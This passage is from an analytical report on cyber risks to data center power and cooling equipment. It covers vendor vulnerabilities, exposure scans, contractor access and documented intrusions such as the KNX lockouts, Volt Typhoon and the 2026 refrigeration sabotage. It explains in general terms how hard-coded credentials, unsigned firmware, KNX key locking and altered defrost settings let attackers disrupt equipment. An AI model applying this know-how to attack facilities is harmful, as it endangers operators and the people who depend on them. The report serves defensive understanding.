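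Version 9.0 fixed all six. In March 2026 Schneider disclosed that version 9.0 and earlier also had hard-coded credentials. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-13957* (2026) rates this flaw's severity at 7.5 and reports that an attacker would need administrator and database credentials, and that a proxy feature, which is off by default, would have to be enabled. Zero Day Initiative's *Schneider Electric EcoStruxure Data Center Expert Hard-coded Password Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) also reports that the attacker must log in. Version 9.1 fixed this flaw, according to the security vendor Aviatrix.

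In June 2026 another advisory disclosed a flaw in versions up to 9.1.2, with a severity of 6.5. An attacker could exploit the way the software processes XML, a common data format, to read sensitive files. One of the six flaws from 2025 was of the same kind. The security company Security Arsenal (2026) points out that this software stores credentials, device settings and a map of the site's equipment. An intruder who only reads files could therefore learn much of what is needed to attack the equipment later.

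The table below summarizes the main flaws. The score for the March 2026 flaw uses the newer version of the scale, so it is not strictly comparable with the rest.

| Product and year | Class of flaw | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| APC Smart-UPS with SmartConnect, 2022 | Authentication bypass; buffer overflow | 9.0 each | New firmware |
| APC Smart-UPS, most series, 2022 | Unsigned firmware | 8.9 | Partial; none for discontinued models |
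| CyberPower PowerPanel Enterprise, 2023 | Authentication bypasses; command injection; hard-coded credentials | 6.7 to 7.5 | Version 2.6.9 |
| Dataprobe iBoot PDU, 2023 | Authentication bypasses; command injection; buffer overflow; hard-coded credentials | 6.7 to 9.8 | Firmware 1.44.08042023 |
| Vertiv RDU101 and IS-UNITY UPS cards, 2025 | Authentication bypass; buffer overflow | 9.8 each | Versions 1.9.1.2 and 8.4.3.1 |
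| Schneider Data Center Expert, July 2025 | Six flaws, including command injection | 6.8 to 10.0 | Version 9.0 |
| Schneider Data Center Expert, March 2026 | Hard-coded credentials | 7.5 | Version 9.1 |
| Trane Tracer SC+, 2026 | Predictable login check; missing authorization; hard-coded credentials and keys; denial of service | 5.8 to 8.1 | Version 6.3 |

Building controls have had similar problems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) listed a CISA advisory for Honeywell's IQ4x BMS controller in one week of March 2026. Its list for the following week included Automated Logic's WebCTRL building software and Data Center Expert.

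### Why the same mistakes recur

Weak authentication is the most common problem in these products. Attackers could bypass the logins on Vertiv's card and the iBoot PDU. Some of the Trane controller's functions required no login, and neither did the main functions of an older chiller for computer rooms. According to CISA's *Rittal Chiller SK 3232-Series*, anyone who could reach the chiller's web interface could turn it off or change its temperature setpoint without a password. A CDU does a comparable job for liquid-cooled racks, so a CDU without a login would give an intruder similar control over the chips' cooling.

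Hard-coded credentials are passwords or keys that a manufacturer builds into every copy of a product. Customers usually can't change them, and someone who finds them in one copy has them for all. They appear in the CyberPower, Dataprobe, Trane and Data Center Expert cases. Schneider Electric's *Security Notification* (2023) also lists them in APC's monitoring software for its Easy UPS line. The shared firmware key in the Smart-UPS was a version of the same mistake.

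Unsigned firmware is less common among these cases, but its effects last longer. Forged firmware can stay in the device and give the attacker permanent access to the network, unlike a stolen password, which stops working when the owner changes it. Armis describes improper signing as a recurring flaw in embedded devices and cites a similar problem it had found in a hospital tube-delivery system.

Manufacturers also buy or share components, so one mistake can appear in unrelated products. After TLStorm, Armis looked for other devices that used NanoSSL and found five more flaws in network switches from Aruba and Avaya. The switches had the same kind of error handling as the UPS. An attacker who controls a switch may be able to remove the separation between office computers and facility equipment.

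Chick told IT Brew that there had been surprisingly little research on data center infrastructure. When researchers look at a product, they often find more than one batch of flaws. Claroty, for example, reported serious flaws in the iBoot line in 2022, a year before Trellix found five others.

### Why patching is slow

Fixing the Smart-UPS flaws took months. Armis reported them to Schneider on October 31, 2021, and both companies announced them on March 8, 2022. At first, fixed firmware was available for only two series. Binary Defense, a security company, advised owners of other models to unplug the network cable or turn off SmartConnect. Schneider added fixes over the following months and had updated its notice to version 7.0 by November 21, according to Schneider Electric's *Security Notification* (2022).

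Schneider described its fix for the firmware-signing flaw as partial. The new firmware also removed the ability to install later updates through the network card, until a future update restored it. This closed one route for forged firmware but also removed a convenient way to update many units remotely. Some discontinued models received no fix, and Schneider recommended replacing them.

Facility equipment often stays in service for many years, and replacing hardware costs more than installing software. Claroty lists Trane's older Tracer SC controller among those affected by the 2026 flaws, but Trane's update is for the newer SC+. CISA's *Trane Tracer* records that Trane planned to end support for the Tracer SC on December 31, 2022 and recommended moving to the SC+.

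Some delays come from how companies distribute and install updates. Owners of Data Center Expert had to ask Schneider's customer service for version 9.0, even though it fixed a flaw of maximum severity. An owner who did so in July 2025 had to update again in March 2026. CISA tells operators to assess the possible effects of any defensive measure before applying it. This is sensible for a UPS or cooling controller that a running data hall depends on, because a failed update could itself cause an outage.

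An operator also has to know that a device exists before updating it. Armis writes that people often install UPS units and forget them. Sharon Brizinov, then Claroty's director of security research, told IT Brew that data center operators often have limited insight into products such as power controllers and building management systems. Both companies sell products that find such devices, so they have a commercial interest in saying this, but the network cards and small controllers described here are easy to overlook. A company that rents data center space may not be able to check, since the facility equipment belongs to the landlord.

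Until a device is fixed, the usual advice is to limit who can connect to it. Armis recommended allowing the Smart-UPS to connect only to a few management computers and Schneider's cloud. It told owners to install the update as well, because a unit that is allowed to contact the cloud remains open to an attacker who can pose as the cloud.

### Whether anyone has used these flaws

The public statements report no attacks that used these flaws. Armis and Schneider said in March 2022 that they had no indication that anyone had exploited TLStorm. SecurityWeek's *Power Management Product Flaws Can Expose Data Centers to Damaging Attacks, Spying* reported that Trellix had found no malicious use of the nine flaws it disclosed by August 2023. In its 2025 advisories on the Vertiv cards and the six Data Center Expert flaws, CISA said it had received no reports of exploitation. It said the same about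 the Trane controller in *ICSA-26-071-01*.

Each of these statements applies only to the date it was made. Attackers often study a flaw after its disclosure, when they can compare the old and new software and some owners have not yet updated. Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in EcoStruxure IT Data Center Expert* (2025) notes that the flaw with a severity of 10.0 already had a public exploit, which is a ready-made program or set of instructions for using a flaw. A public exploit makes an attack easier, but it is not evidence that one has happened.

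According to Armis, attackers remotely hacked UPS units and many other devices in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Armis does not link that attack to the TLStorm flaws. An intruder with an operator's stolen password can switch off a UPS without exploiting any flaw in it.

Attacks on this equipment may also go unnoticed. Armis warns that someone could take over a Smart-UPS without any sign of attack, and that ordinary security software does not cover such devices. If a UPS shut down unexpectedly, staff would probably suspect a fault first and might never examine its firmware. The lack of reported attacks on UPSs and PDUs is therefore weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for office computers.

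## How attackers could reach facility equipment: exposed devices and vendor connections

An attacker can exploit a flaw in a UPS card or a cooling controller only if they can reach the device. Few of these devices accept connections directly from the internet, so attackers are more likely to go through another machine in the building or a company that services the equipment.

### Claroty's survey of 750,000 devices

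In July 2026 Claroty published *State of CPS Security* (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems), a survey of more than 750,000 devices in what it calls the world's biggest data center facilities. The survey classes 174,577 of them as data center infrastructure, such as power, cooling and building management equipment. According to Claroty, only 0.4% of these are directly on the internet, but 18% are "one hop" away from a system with risky internet connections.

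| Equipment | Devices | Directly exposed | One hop away | Share one hop away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDUs | 6,486 | 14 | 2,668 | 41% |
| Cooling | 3,695 | 1 | 1,204 | 33% (32% in the summary) |
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 5,833 | 20% |
| BMS | 39,335 | 266 | 5,410 | 14% |
| All infrastructure | 174,577 | 993 | 32,157 | 18% |

Some of Claroty's numbers don't agree. The 993 directly exposed devices are 0.57% of the total, not 0.4%, and another table lists 66,395 BMS devices instead of 39,335. Both BMS totals must include individual controllers as well as central systems, since a building has only one or a few central systems. Still, direct exposure is below 1% on all of these figures.

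Twice as many BMS devices as PDUs are one hop away, and a central BMS can command far more equipment than a PDU can. Claroty emphasizes the PDUs instead because a high percentage of them are one hop away.

### What "one hop" implies

Suppose a BMS workstation sends commands to the chillers and also downloads weather forecasts from the internet. An attacker who took over the workstation could command the chillers, even though the chillers have no internet connection of their own.

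The chillers would apparently still count as one hop away even if the machine in the middle were a server that only collects temperatures, behind a firewall that blocks any attempt to change a setting. The measure shows that a device exchanges traffic with a machine that an outsider might be able to take over, but not that the outsider can take it over or that the link carries commands as well as readings.

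How hard it is to take over the machine in the middle depends on how it connects to the internet, which Claroty describes in several ways. In some places Claroty calls the machine "internet-exposed", which suggests that anyone can try to connect to it. In others it says the machine makes "risky outbound connections". An outsider can't simply connect to such a machine, and has to control the far end of its connection or trick it into fetching something malicious, much as an attacker using TLStorm had to pose as Schneider's cloud. The press release from Claroty (2026) also includes directly exposed devices in the PDU and cooling percentages. There are too few of those to matter, but separating incoming from outgoing connections could change the results a lot.

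Reaching the equipment is probably harder for attackers than commanding it. Claroty found that 88% of BMS devices and 86% of UPS units used insecure protocols, mainly BACnet and Modbus, so an attacker on the right network may not need a software flaw. Flaws that attackers are known to have exploited somewhere were rare in this equipment, affecting only 101 of 16,057 UPS units and about 1% of BMS devices.

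Claroty does not give the share of devices that are one hop away and also use an insecure protocol, which would be the most useful number. If its BMS percentages describe the same devices, that share could be anything from 2% (14 + 88 − 100) to 14%.

Claroty also does not say how many sites the devices came from or how it chose those sites. The sample presumably consists of Claroty's customers, because mapping which devices communicate with each other requires access to the network. These customers may have better security than average because they pay for it, or worse because a problem led them to buy it. A few sites could also dominate the results. With two PDUs per rack, the 2,668 PDUs one hop away would serve 1,334 racks, which would fit in a single large data center.

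Claroty also has a commercial interest in the measure, because it sells software that finds and closes indirect routes. Counting those routes produces a number 32 times larger than counting direct exposure. The measure is sound in principle, since intruders do move from machine to machine. But the 18% figure counts places to check, so it doesn't measure how much equipment an attacker could switch off.

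### What internet-wide scans count

Scans from outside can find exposed devices without relying on a company's customer list. A scanner sends requests to huge numbers of public internet addresses and records which ones reply in BACnet, Modbus or a similar protocol. It can't detect devices behind a firewall, and it usually can't tell who owns the devices it finds.

The most recent scan is *An Invisible Attack Surface*, published in 2026 by the security vendor TrendAI. It used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to look for devices within a kilometer of 1,063 US data centers. The researchers filtered duplicates, decoys and doubtful cases out of 73,847 records, leaving 6,300 findings on 3,991 addresses. BACnet accounted for 58% of the findings. Another 23% used the protocol of Niagara, a Honeywell platform that brings different building systems under one dashboard.

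"Within a kilometer" is misleading because Shodan estimates a device's location from its internet provider's registration records, which often give one point in a city center for a whole block of addresses. By TrendAI's own analysis, 92% of the devices fall into 15 such clusters, and 925 of them are mapped to a single point. The devices could be in a data center, in the office next door or across town.

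TrendAI argues that this limitation "strengthens our core finding" because the exposed devices are real wherever they are. They are real, but the scan gives little reason to think that most of them belong to data centers. Only 100 of the 1,063 data centers had any exposed device "nearby". The same problem affects the claim that newer sites are worse. The rate was 13.1% for sites with permits since 2021 and 4.9% for those with permits from before 2010, but these rates partly measure how close each site is to a provider's registered point.

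TrendAI's best evidence of exposed data center equipment is 16 devices from Vertiv, including its Liebert line. Vertiv makes power and cooling equipment for computer rooms, so even these devices could be in an ordinary company's server room rather than a data center.

Worldwide counts are much larger and even less specific. In *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, Umbelino (2026), of the security company Bitsight, counted about 180,000 exposed addresses a month in 2025 across 15 protocols. One of these protocols is used by apcupsd, a free program that manages APC UPS units. Its exposure in Germany grew by 109%, which Umbelino links to Frankfurt's many data centers. But the scan detects the program on a computer, not the UPS itself, and does not show whether the computer is in a data center.

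In 2024, Censys' *Internet-Connected Industrial Control Systems (Part One)* reported roughly 1,700 administration pages open to the internet in the UK, more than 80% of them for building controls. Cyble's *Data Centers facing The risk of cyberattacks* (2022) focused on data center equipment. Cyble found more than 20,000 exposed interfaces for DCIM software, cooling, UPS units, PDUs and transfer switches, many with default passwords, according to DatacenterDynamics' *More than 20,000 data center management and monitoring applications exposed online*. Offices and telephone exchanges use much of the same equipment, so these counts may include sites that aren't data centers. Both companies also sell security services, which gives them a commercial interest in such findings.

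### How the counts go wrong

Counts of exposed devices can vary widely with the counting method. Each industrial protocol has a usual port, which is a numbered channel on a computer, but unrelated software can use the same port. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) found that counting every host with such a port open gave about 23 times as many hosts as counting only those that completed an exchange in an industrial protocol.

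Some of the hosts that complete the exchange are honeypots, decoys that researchers and security companies set up to study attackers. Mladenov and colleagues estimated that honeypots made up 15% of apparently exposed industrial systems in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. They identified the honeypots by the default values that known honeypot software returns, by unusually large numbers of open ports, and by whether the address belonged to a hosting company.

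Under their hosting rule, Mladenov and colleagues treated any industrial controls on a hosting network as probable decoys, reasoning that such equipment "would be highly unusual" in a data center. This makes sense for a factory controller, but they would also discard a hosting company's own cooling controller if it were exposed on that company's network. The resulting worldwide total could be more accurate overall but still omit exposed data center equipment.

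Duplicates also inflate the totals. Only 68% of the addresses that Mladenov and colleagues judged real in January 2024 appeared again in April, largely because internet providers had moved the same devices to new addresses. Adding up a year of scans would therefore count many devices several times. In *Industrial Control Systems*, Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2019) reduced 48,803 BACnet responses from three weeks of scans to about 13,200 devices.

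Researchers often can't identify the owner of an exposed device, which makes it hard to warn anyone. Umbelino could trace most addresses only to an internet provider, and many devices connect through mobile networks. An operator that hasn't heard from a researcher therefore can't assume its own equipment is safe.

### Why vendors keep a connection

Chillers, large UPS units and generators need specialists to service them, and the nearest one may be hours away. With a remote connection, a technician can read a chiller's fault codes, check the condition of UPS batteries or confirm that a generator passed its test run. TrendAI lists maintenance, troubleshooting and software updates as the usual reasons for remote access.

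The easiest way to give a technician remote access to building equipment is to assign the equipment a fixed public address and have a router forward connections to it, but this exposes the equipment to the internet. A virtual private network (VPN), which makes the technician log in to an encrypted connection first, takes more work. Facilities teams sometimes order a separate business internet line for building equipment without involving the IT department, so the traffic never passes through the firewall that protects the servers. In a rented hall, the tenant may not know that the line exists.

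Some of these connections only send readings to the vendor. Others let a technician change setpoints, restart a controller or install firmware, and an intruder who takes over the connection can do the same. Trane's remote diagnostic service, described earlier, is one example.

A break-in at one site can spread to others that share a contractor. Umbelino gives the example of an integrator (a company that installs and configures control systems) that sets up identical controllers for twenty customers. An attacker who gets into one site can use the same password and open port at the other nineteen. Breaking into the integrator could be even quicker, because its computers may hold the logins for every customer.

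A company may plan to move its computing to a second data center if the first one fails, but an attacker with a contractor's login that works at both could disrupt them at the same time. Separate credentials for each site, and contractor connections that stay off until a technician needs them, make such an attack much harder.

### Target: a cooling contractor, but not the cooling

The 2013 breach of the US retailer Target is the standard example of an attack through a cooling contractor. The attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. They had first used infected emails to steal login details from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which draws on press reports and expert analyses.

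*Statement on Target data breach by HVAC vendor Fazio Mechanical Services*, published by Dissent (2014), says that Fazio's connection to Target was only for billing, contracts and project management, and that the company did not remotely monitor or control Target's heating, cooling or refrigeration. People often assume that Fazio was connected to the stores' cooling equipment. ACHR News' *Target Credit Card Info Stolen Using HVACR Contractor’s Network Access* (2014) repeats one expert's guess that the contractor monitored energy use and temperatures, which Fazio's president denied.

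The attackers went from a billing account to Target's cash registers, and public reports do not describe them accessing any refrigeration equipment. How they moved through Target's network is not publicly established. The Senate report suggests that Target had failed to isolate its most sensitive systems. Verizon investigators, hired by Target days after the breach, found that nothing inside the network prevented access to every cash register in every store, according to Krebs on Security's *Inside Target Corp., Days After 2013 Breach* (2015).

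If a data center has a contractor's billing account and the BMS on the same poorly divided network, an attacker who steals the billing login could use it as a first step toward reaching the chillers. Dividing the network into zones is meant to prevent this.

### Johnson Controls: inside the vendor

Johnson Controls makes the Metasys building management system, so a break-in at the company raises the question of whether attackers could reach its customers' buildings. The company discovered a ransomware attack on September 24, 2023. Johnson Controls' *Notice of Data Breach* (2025) reports that the intruder had access from February 1, almost eight months earlier, and took data.

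The attack disrupted Johnson Controls' business applications and cost the company $27 million in the last quarter of 2023, including $4 million in lost and deferred revenue, according to Facilities Dive. In a regulatory filing that Energy Central quotes, the company said the attack affected part of its internal IT. It said it had seen no evidence of any impact on its digital products, including Metasys and its OpenBlue cloud platform.

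This assessment comes from Johnson Controls, which had strong reason to reassure its customers. But no public report contradicts it, and there is no known case of the intruder moving from the company's network into a customer's building systems. Eight months of access would have given a patient attacker time to try, although a ransomware group can make money from the vendor's own files without learning how building equipment works.

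The stolen data could matter even if the intruder never touched a customer's equipment. According to an internal Department of Homeland Security memo reported in *DHS investigating whether floor plans and other security information were exposed* (Alvarez and Lyngaas, 2023), Johnson Controls held sensitive contracts depicting the physical security of many of the department's buildings. Officials were trying to find out whether the attackers had taken floor plans. A vendor that works on data centers may hold equipment lists, network details and similar floor plans, which would stay accurate even after passwords were changed.

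## Break-ins at building systems and data center operators

A "breached" data center can mean very different things. The intruder may have entered the operator's business network, which holds email and invoices, or a portal where customers request services. It is more serious if the intruder can see the screens that show temperatures and battery levels, and more serious still if they can send commands to the equipment. The best-documented cases of intruders controlling equipment come from ordinary buildings rather than data centers.

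### Google's Sydney office

In 2013 Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle, researchers at the security company Cylance, got administrator access to the BMS of Google's Wharf 7 office in Sydney. According to Cylance's *Google's Buildings Hackable* (2013), they came across the system while scanning the internet for exposed control systems. It ran on Niagara, the building platform that TrendAI's scan also looked for.

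The device's software was slightly out of date, and the researchers used a flaw in it to copy a configuration file containing every user's username and encoded password. They decoded the administrator's password, logged in and looked through the control panels, which included a plan of the third floor with its water and air-conditioning systems. iTnews' *Researchers gain root to Google Australia's office system* reports that Tridium, the Honeywell company that makes Niagara, had released patches for the flaws the year before.

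The researchers changed nothing. They wrote under a picture of one button that they didn't know what it did and were afraid to test it. Cylance wrote that they could have taken over the device's operating system ("root") but did not, although the iTnews headline suggests that they did. Google took the system offline soon after the researchers reported it.

Google replied that the access would have allowed control of heating and cooling only, according to the news story *Google Left Heating, Cooling System Open to Hackers*. That is a fair defense for an office, where the worst result is probably discomfort, but in a data hall cooling is one of the two things an attacker would most want to control.

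Cylance had found more than 25,000 Niagara systems exposed to the internet, so Google's mistake was common. The case doesn't show how much an intruder could have done with the access, because nobody tried a command or tested the equipment's own limits.

### The KNX lockouts in Germany

Attackers went much further in an office building in Germany in 2021. The building used KNX, a standard for building controls common in Europe. KNX lets light switches, thermostats, shutter motors and ventilation controls from different makers exchange messages. It has no central controller, so each device stores its own program.

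The engineering firm that had installed the system lost contact with hundreds of devices. The attackers had wiped three-quarters of them and locked them with a password, according to Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021). For several weeks, people had to turn the lights on and off at the central circuit breakers. In the talk *House of Br1cks*, Eberstaller, one of the specialists who restored the system, describes what appears to be the same building and says that heating, ventilation and shutters also failed. A dentist's equipment stopped working because it needed compressed air.

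The attackers had misused a security feature. A KNX device can have a key that is needed to change its program. If the installer never sets a key, anyone who can reach the device can set one, and the owner may then be unable to reprogram or reset it. CISA's *KNX Protocol* (2023) rates the severity of this flaw at 7.5.

The manufacturers told the firm they couldn't retrieve the key. They recommended replacing the devices, which would have cost more than $100,000, according to Eberstaller. The firm instead sent four locked devices to Limes Security, a company that specializes in industrial controls. Its researchers recovered the key from one device whose memory wasn't read-protected, and the same key opened all four. The firm still had the original programs and got the building running again within 30 minutes of receiving the key.

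The recovery depended on luck. Peter Panholzer of Limes told Dark Reading that it would have been much harder if every device had had a different password. If all the devices had protected their memory properly, the owner would probably have had to replace them, just as if they had been permanently damaged, even though the hardware was intact.

The attack also erased a common safeguard, the local controllers that usually keep a building running without its central computers. An office can manage for weeks with people working the circuit breakers by hand, but a data hall that lost its ventilation controllers would have far less time to improvise. The published accounts do not identify any of the affected buildings as a data center.

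The attackers probably entered through a KNX gateway that was reachable from the internet. Eberstaller calls this a theory, because the system kept no logs. The attackers left no ransom note, so their motive is also unknown. In December 2021 another European firm told Limes about a similar lockout. It suspected a gateway that builders had installed temporarily and forgotten to remove. By November 2022 the attackers had hit at least 20 buildings, according to Ampere News' *Cyber crooks are hacking the lights and heating* (2022).

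On July 15, 2026, CISA (2026) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Inside Lighting's *U.S. Issues Cybersecurity Warning for Building Automation Protocol* (2026) treats this as confirmation that the attacks never stopped. CISA's notice cites "evidence of active exploitation" but names no victims and gives no dates, so the evidence could come from recent attacks or older ones.

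There is no software patch because the weakness is in the standard. The KNX Association advises installers to set the key on every project and give it to the building's owner. A more secure version, KNX Secure, has existed since 2015, but Claroty's *Managing KNX Risks in Retail BMS* (2026) explains that it is optional and that existing installations don't get it automatically. Inside Lighting reports that scans still find more than 16,000 potentially vulnerable systems on the internet, mostly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

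### Ransomware and stolen logins at data center operators

The known intrusions at data center companies mostly involved the operators' office computers and customer services. CyrusOne, a US company that rents out data center space, suffered a ransomware attack in December 2019. It said the attack encrypted devices belonging to six managed services customers, mainly at a New York data center, but did not affect its rental of space and network connections.

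Equinix, one of the world's largest data center operators, disclosed in September 2020 that it had found ransomware on some of its internal systems. It said its data centers remained fully operational. Most of its customers run their own servers in its data centers, and the company said the attack had not affected that equipment.

Both accounts come from companies with a strong reason to reassure customers. Their claim that the halls kept running is credible, because hundreds of tenants would have noticed a power or cooling failure in a shared building. But tenants would not have noticed an intruder who only looked at the BMS, so the companies' statements are weaker evidence that nobody reached the equipment's controls.

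In February 2023, Bloomberg and the security company Resecurity reported that hackers had stolen logins to the customer support portals of two data center operators, GDS in Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres in Singapore. The logins belonged to staff at large international companies that rented space from the operators. Both operators said the stolen logins posed no risk to their customers' computer systems or data.

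An intruder can cause physical effects through a support portal, even though such portals do not normally control chillers or breakers. Data center tenants often use them to arrange visits or ask on-site technicians to work on their servers. An intruder with a tenant's login might be able to get a stranger admitted to the building or have a technician unplug a machine. The operator can block this by confirming unusual requests by phone. Bloomberg also reported that the hackers had passwords for GDS surveillance cameras, which would have let them watch the halls.

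### Volt Typhoon and the cooling of server rooms

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. On February 7, 2024, US agencies and their partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published an advisory about it, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024). Its wording is narrower than people sometimes suggest when they cite it as evidence that China has prepared to attack data center cooling.

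The group usually gets in through a flaw in a router, firewall or other network device that faces the internet. It then obtains an administrator's login and copies the central database of the victim's user accounts, which includes scrambled versions of their passwords. After working out the passwords on its own computers, it can log in as a member of staff. It mostly uses software already on the victim's machines, which makes its activity look like routine administration. The agencies saw signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

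These accounts can also give access to operational technology. If staff log in to a BMS workstation with the same accounts they use for email, someone who steals the account database can log in to the workstation too. The agencies wrote that such access "enables potential disruptions", such as "manipulating heating, ventilation, and air conditioning (HVAC) systems ..." or disrupting energy and water controls.

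The advisory describes the potential effects of the access and does not report that the group changed the temperature of any server room. The term "server rooms" is also broader than "data centers", since water companies and ports have server rooms too. The agencies mainly found the group in the communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater sectors.

What they observed was serious enough:

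- The group tested whether manufacturers' default passwords would open OT equipment connected to the victims' account systems.
- At one victim it moved from the office network to a control system and was in a position to reach another.
- At a water utility it spent nine months moving between servers. It reached one next to the OT and looked through saved connections that may have given it access to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.
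- In one confirmed break-in, which may have been at the same utility, it collected diagrams and documents about OT, including relays and switchgear, from a file server and probably took them.

In some cases the group could also have accessed surveillance cameras. The documents about relays and switchgear would help someone plan an attack like the Aurora test.

The agencies have "high confidence" that the group is preparing to disrupt OT, and they argue that its choice of targets does not fit ordinary spying. Investigations inside the victims' networks provide strong evidence of access, but the agencies are inferring the group's purpose. A government might collect this kind of access to have the option of disruption in a crisis, without having decided to use it. The precautions for a data center are the same in either case: separating facility equipment accounts from office accounts and changing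 default passwords.

There have probably been more break-ins than the known cases. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, called those cases "likely the tip of the iceberg" in TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024). The Hacker News' *Volt Typhoon Used Covert Silent Train Network in Four Zero-Day Exploitation Campaigns* (October 2026) reported that researchers at Lumen Technologies had linked Volt Typhoon to a hidden network of hijacked routers and other devices. The network, which has since been disrupted, helped the group break in and keep its access without being traced.

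### The Killnet claim about 120,000 UPS units

In April 2026 the Russian hacktivist group Killnet reportedly attacked STOR, a French data center, and Alpha Technologies, a supplier of backup power. The group claimed access to 120,000 UPS units across 6,000 networks. The claim became widely known in July, when Claroty included it in its survey of data center devices and called the reported attack "a significant breach with potential global impact".

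Claroty's source is a single post on X by Vecert, a threat intelligence company. Vecert said the attackers had taken energy and monitoring data and compromised backup power systems supplied by Alpha Technologies. Claroty also reproduces images the attackers released of screens showing the status and location of equipment, but its caption refers only to their "alleged control" of the screens. Antipov (2026), in *Не нужно ломать сервер — хватит системы охлаждения. Найдено слабое место дата-центров*, repeated Claroty's account for Russian readers two days after Claroty published it, so the article doesn't add independent support.

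The numbers average 20 UPS units per network across thousands of networks, which doesn't fit a single data center. If they are real, they more likely describe a supplier's monitoring service with many customers than the equipment at STOR. The incident would then be a vendor breach like those in the previous section, potentially much larger than any intrusion at a single site.

Screens that show status and location suggest that the attackers could see the equipment, but do not prove that they could switch it off. There is no public report of a UPS switching off. STOR, Alpha Technologies and the French authorities do not appear to have confirmed the attack. A statement from any of them would help verify it, as would a sample of the device records that customers could check against their own units.

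Hacktivists also have a record of making inaccurate claims. ANSSI (2026), the French cybersecurity agency, writes that attackers "noisily (but not always truthfully)" claim responsibility for attacks. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) reports that a pro-Russian group made claims about the 2026 refrigeration attacks, which France attributed to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. For now, the STOR case is best treated as an unconfirmed claim of access to a monitoring system.

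### Gladstone's $20,000 attack on a $2 billion site

Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI and security, made two other claims that people often repeat. One is that a $20,000 attack could stop a $2 billion AI data center for six to twelve months. The other is that someone has already attempted such an attack.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) estimates that a strike costing $20,000 to $30,000 could destroy a key data center component that would take at least six months to repair. The estimate combines two answers Harris and Harris heard when they toured a data center in November 2024 with former special forces and intelligence personnel. One special forces operator judged that a strike could destroy the component for "under 20k", and the site's security lead said of the repair time, "A year? Six months at least."

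The figure combines one person's estimate of the cost with another person's quick guess about the repair. It appears under the heading "Physical security", and the operator was talking about a strike that destroys a component. In a discussion of hacking, readers could easily mistake the figure for an estimate of what a cyberattack would cost.

The authors removed the component and the method from the public version, so outsiders can't check whether the site had a spare or whether losing one part would stop everything. The repair time is plausible if the part was something like a large transformer, since the authors say many critical components are on back order for years. They also report that simple, cheap additions could block the cheapest versions of the attack, so some sites may already have fixed the problem.

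The attempted attack is even harder to assess. Perrigo reports in the TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that it came up in conversations with national security officials and data center operators for the report the article covers. The attackers targeted one component, and success would have shut down the whole site for months. TIME's account doesn't include the site, the date, the component, the attacker, whether the attack was cyber or physical, or why it failed. The sources may well have had good information, but nothing has been made public that anyone else could verify.

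Elsewhere, Harris and Harris call the PLCs in power and cooling systems "under-appreciated attack channels" and warn that Chinese-made parts could contain hidden means of sabotage. This supply-chain concern is reasonable, but it is separate from the $20,000 estimate, which is not evidence about hacking.

### How far each intruder got

The table gives the furthest point that the public evidence supports in each case.

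| Case | Furthest point reached | Effect on facility equipment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Sydney office, 2013 | Control of equipment, which the researchers did not use | None | The researchers' own account |
| KNX lockouts, from 2021 | Control of equipment | Lighting, heating, ventilation and shutters lost, for weeks in one building | Accounts by the specialists who restored control |
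| CyrusOne, 2019 | Managed customers' computers | None reported | Company statement |
| Equinix, 2020 | Business network | None reported | Company statement |
| GDS and ST Telemedia, 2023 | Customer portals; camera passwords at GDS | None reported | Resecurity and Bloomberg |
| Volt Typhoon, 2024 | A control system at one victim, not identified as a data center | None reported | Government investigations |
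| Killnet and STOR, 2026 | Unconfirmed; the images suggest facility monitoring | None reported | Attackers' claim, passed on by Vecert |
| Attempt described by Gladstone's authors, 2025 | Unknown | None; the attempt failed | Unnamed officials and operators |

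## The 2026 sabotage of refrigeration controllers in Europe

On the night of October 11 to 12, 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French sites, mostly supermarkets. Large amounts of food spoiled, and at least 15 fires started. Three weeks later a second wave hit businesses in about a dozen European countries. None of the publicly named victims is a data center, but no other known attack has used cooling controls to do physical harm at so many sites at once.

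### The first night in France

The main official account is *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), by the Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber, which brings together France's cybersecurity agency, military cyber command and intelligence services. The center found that the attackers had broken into the controllers overnight and set the defrosting equipment to high temperatures.

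Freezers need regular defrosting because moisture from the air freezes onto the cold coil and blocks the airflow. To defrost, the controller stops cooling and warms the coil, often with an electric heater. If an intruder makes defrosting hotter or longer, the same equipment heats the food. Temperatures at an Intermarché supermarket in Gradignan reportedly reached about 50 °C, according to DomainTools Investigations.

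The victims included Casino, Leclerc, Coopérative U, Metro, Carrefour and Intermarché stores, several small butchers, a slaughterhouse and some food factories. One supermarket owner estimated that the total cost could reach tens of millions of euros, according to the Reuters article *French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks* (Satter and Stargardter, 2026). French authorities also linked the attack to the simultaneous targeting of Schneider Electric equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, where the effects were moderate.

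Fifteen fires at 700 sites is a rate of about 2%. The authorities have not explained why some equipment burned and most did not. A heater with its own cut-off switch would stop at a safe temperature whatever the controller commanded, so the wiring and condition of each unit probably determined whether it burned.

Much of the equipment came from the Danish company Danfoss. Danfoss said most of its affected controllers were either old models that no longer received security updates or newer ones running outdated firmware (Poireault, 2026, *France*, Infosecurity Magazine). The attackers also hit Copeland and Dixell controllers (Kovacs, 2026, *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers*).

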